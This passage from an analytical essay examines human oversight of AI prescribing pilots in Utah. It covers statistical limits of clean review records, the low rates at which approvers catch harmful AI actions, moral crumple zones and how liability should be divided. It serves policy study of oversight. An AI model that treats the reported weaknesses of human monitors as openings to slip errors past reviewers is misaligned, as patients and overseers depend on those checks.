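The first stage can protect later patients only by providing evidence about the system. Suppose physicians check 100 prescriptions and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)^100

The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

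*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A record of 100 cases without an error is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or 300 mistakes in the next 10,000 prescriptions. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A clean record over 500 patients would lower it to 0.6%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients. A 3% error rate may be acceptable if the typical error is a cream that doesn't work, but not if it is a dangerous allergic reaction.

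This calculation assumes that physicians notice every error. If they catch only a fraction *d* of the errors, a clean record gives a bound of roughly 3% divided by *d*:

| Errors caught | Upper bound on the error rate after 100 clean cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 75% (two reviewers who each catch half, independently) | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 13.6% (the rate for Anthropic's testers) | 22% |

Physicians checking acne prescriptions should do far better than testers clicking through commands, but nobody has published their detection rate. Nolla could estimate it by mixing deliberately wrong prescriptions with the real ones and intercepting them before they reached patients. It could also have physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Physicians who see it first may accept a choice they would never have made themselves, inflating the agreement rate.

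The agreement target is also less demanding than it sounds. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. If physicians would reject 8% of a system's prescriptions, it would still have about an 18% chance of reaching the target. But a disagreement is not necessarily an error, since two competent physicians may prefer different creams.

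Nolla has other evidence. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's medical adviser, the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company also reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Like the first 100 approvals, this evidence helps predict later results only if the later patients are similar and the system stays the same. If Nolla extends the service to teenagers, as its adviser hopes, or changes the underlying model, it should start counting again for the part that changed.

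Once the system issues prescriptions directly, a physician can no longer stop a bad one before the patient receives it. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a random 10% sample will include only one of them on average. The sample can still reveal a problem and so protect future patients, but by then current patients may already have used the treatment.

A physician who approved the 60th prescription did not authorise the 700th, which is permitted by the patient's consent and the state's agreement to relax some of its rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and states that Utah is not endorsing the technology. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs, so the company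 cannot use them to avoid responsibility for a prescription that nobody approved. Federal law may add other requirements, because Utah can relax only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Blame without control

Utah's agreement avoids a problem that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argued that people who operate automated systems can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts blamed the pilots and gave less attention to how automation had left them with little practice at flying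 by hand in such conditions.

A person in this position faced criminal charges after a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised Vasquez's inattention, but also Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, but Uber had given drivers the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and it could have expected some of them to stop paying attention.

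Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Worse, the promise of oversight can make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system, because officials can point to the person in charge of checking it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

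A dispute over an earlier Utah pilot shows how a sign-off can become an argument for continuing. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians check its work as it happens for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state, strongly recommending that it suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answer was reasonable at the time, but it no longer holds once the first stage ends, and the pilot's purpose is to move beyond that stage. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

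Doctronic's record so far shows little sign of serious danger. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. The first stage also included a real check, since the reviewers were trained physicians who could stop a refill. Green's criticism applies more strongly to a system whose owners rely on approvals but never measure which errors the approvers catch.

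Recent experiments suggest that Green is too pessimistic about people's abilities but right to demand evidence. Overseers' detection rates varied widely:

| Experiment | Harmful or unwanted actions refused |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, with one dangerous command in a long session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with an ordinary prompt | 45% |
| Yan's participants, approving each action described in plain words | 60% |
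| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with the ledger | 76% |

The experiments used different people and tasks, so design does not explain all the differences between their results. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, however, did the same task with different screens. The company that builds the product chooses what the screen shows and how many requests the product sends. A company that knows its users miss most of the dangerous commands can predict the resulting harm better than any one user can, which is a good reason not to let it shift all the responsibility to the user who approved them.

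Approvals by named people can still be useful. In a 2025 article on the AI Act, Ana Maria Corrêa and co-authors give accountability as one reason to assign oversight to particular people. A rejected job applicant can ask such a person to look again, and the person can give a reason or reverse the decision. This is valuable even if the overseer misses many errors, because the applicant may point out one that the overseer would never have found alone. But the overseer needs time to look at the case and authority to change the result. The overseer lacks that authority in practice if a manager treats every refusal as a delay to be explained.

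The first person to contact after a mistake is not necessarily the one who is liable for it. A fair division of liability would hold overseers responsible for ignoring a danger they had the time, information and authority to stop, and the company responsible for mistakes its design made likely. To apply this division, a court would need to know what the overseer saw, so a log that records only the word "approved" would not help much. The company would also have to keep a copy of the screen and record how long the overseer spent on it and how many other requests they handled that day.
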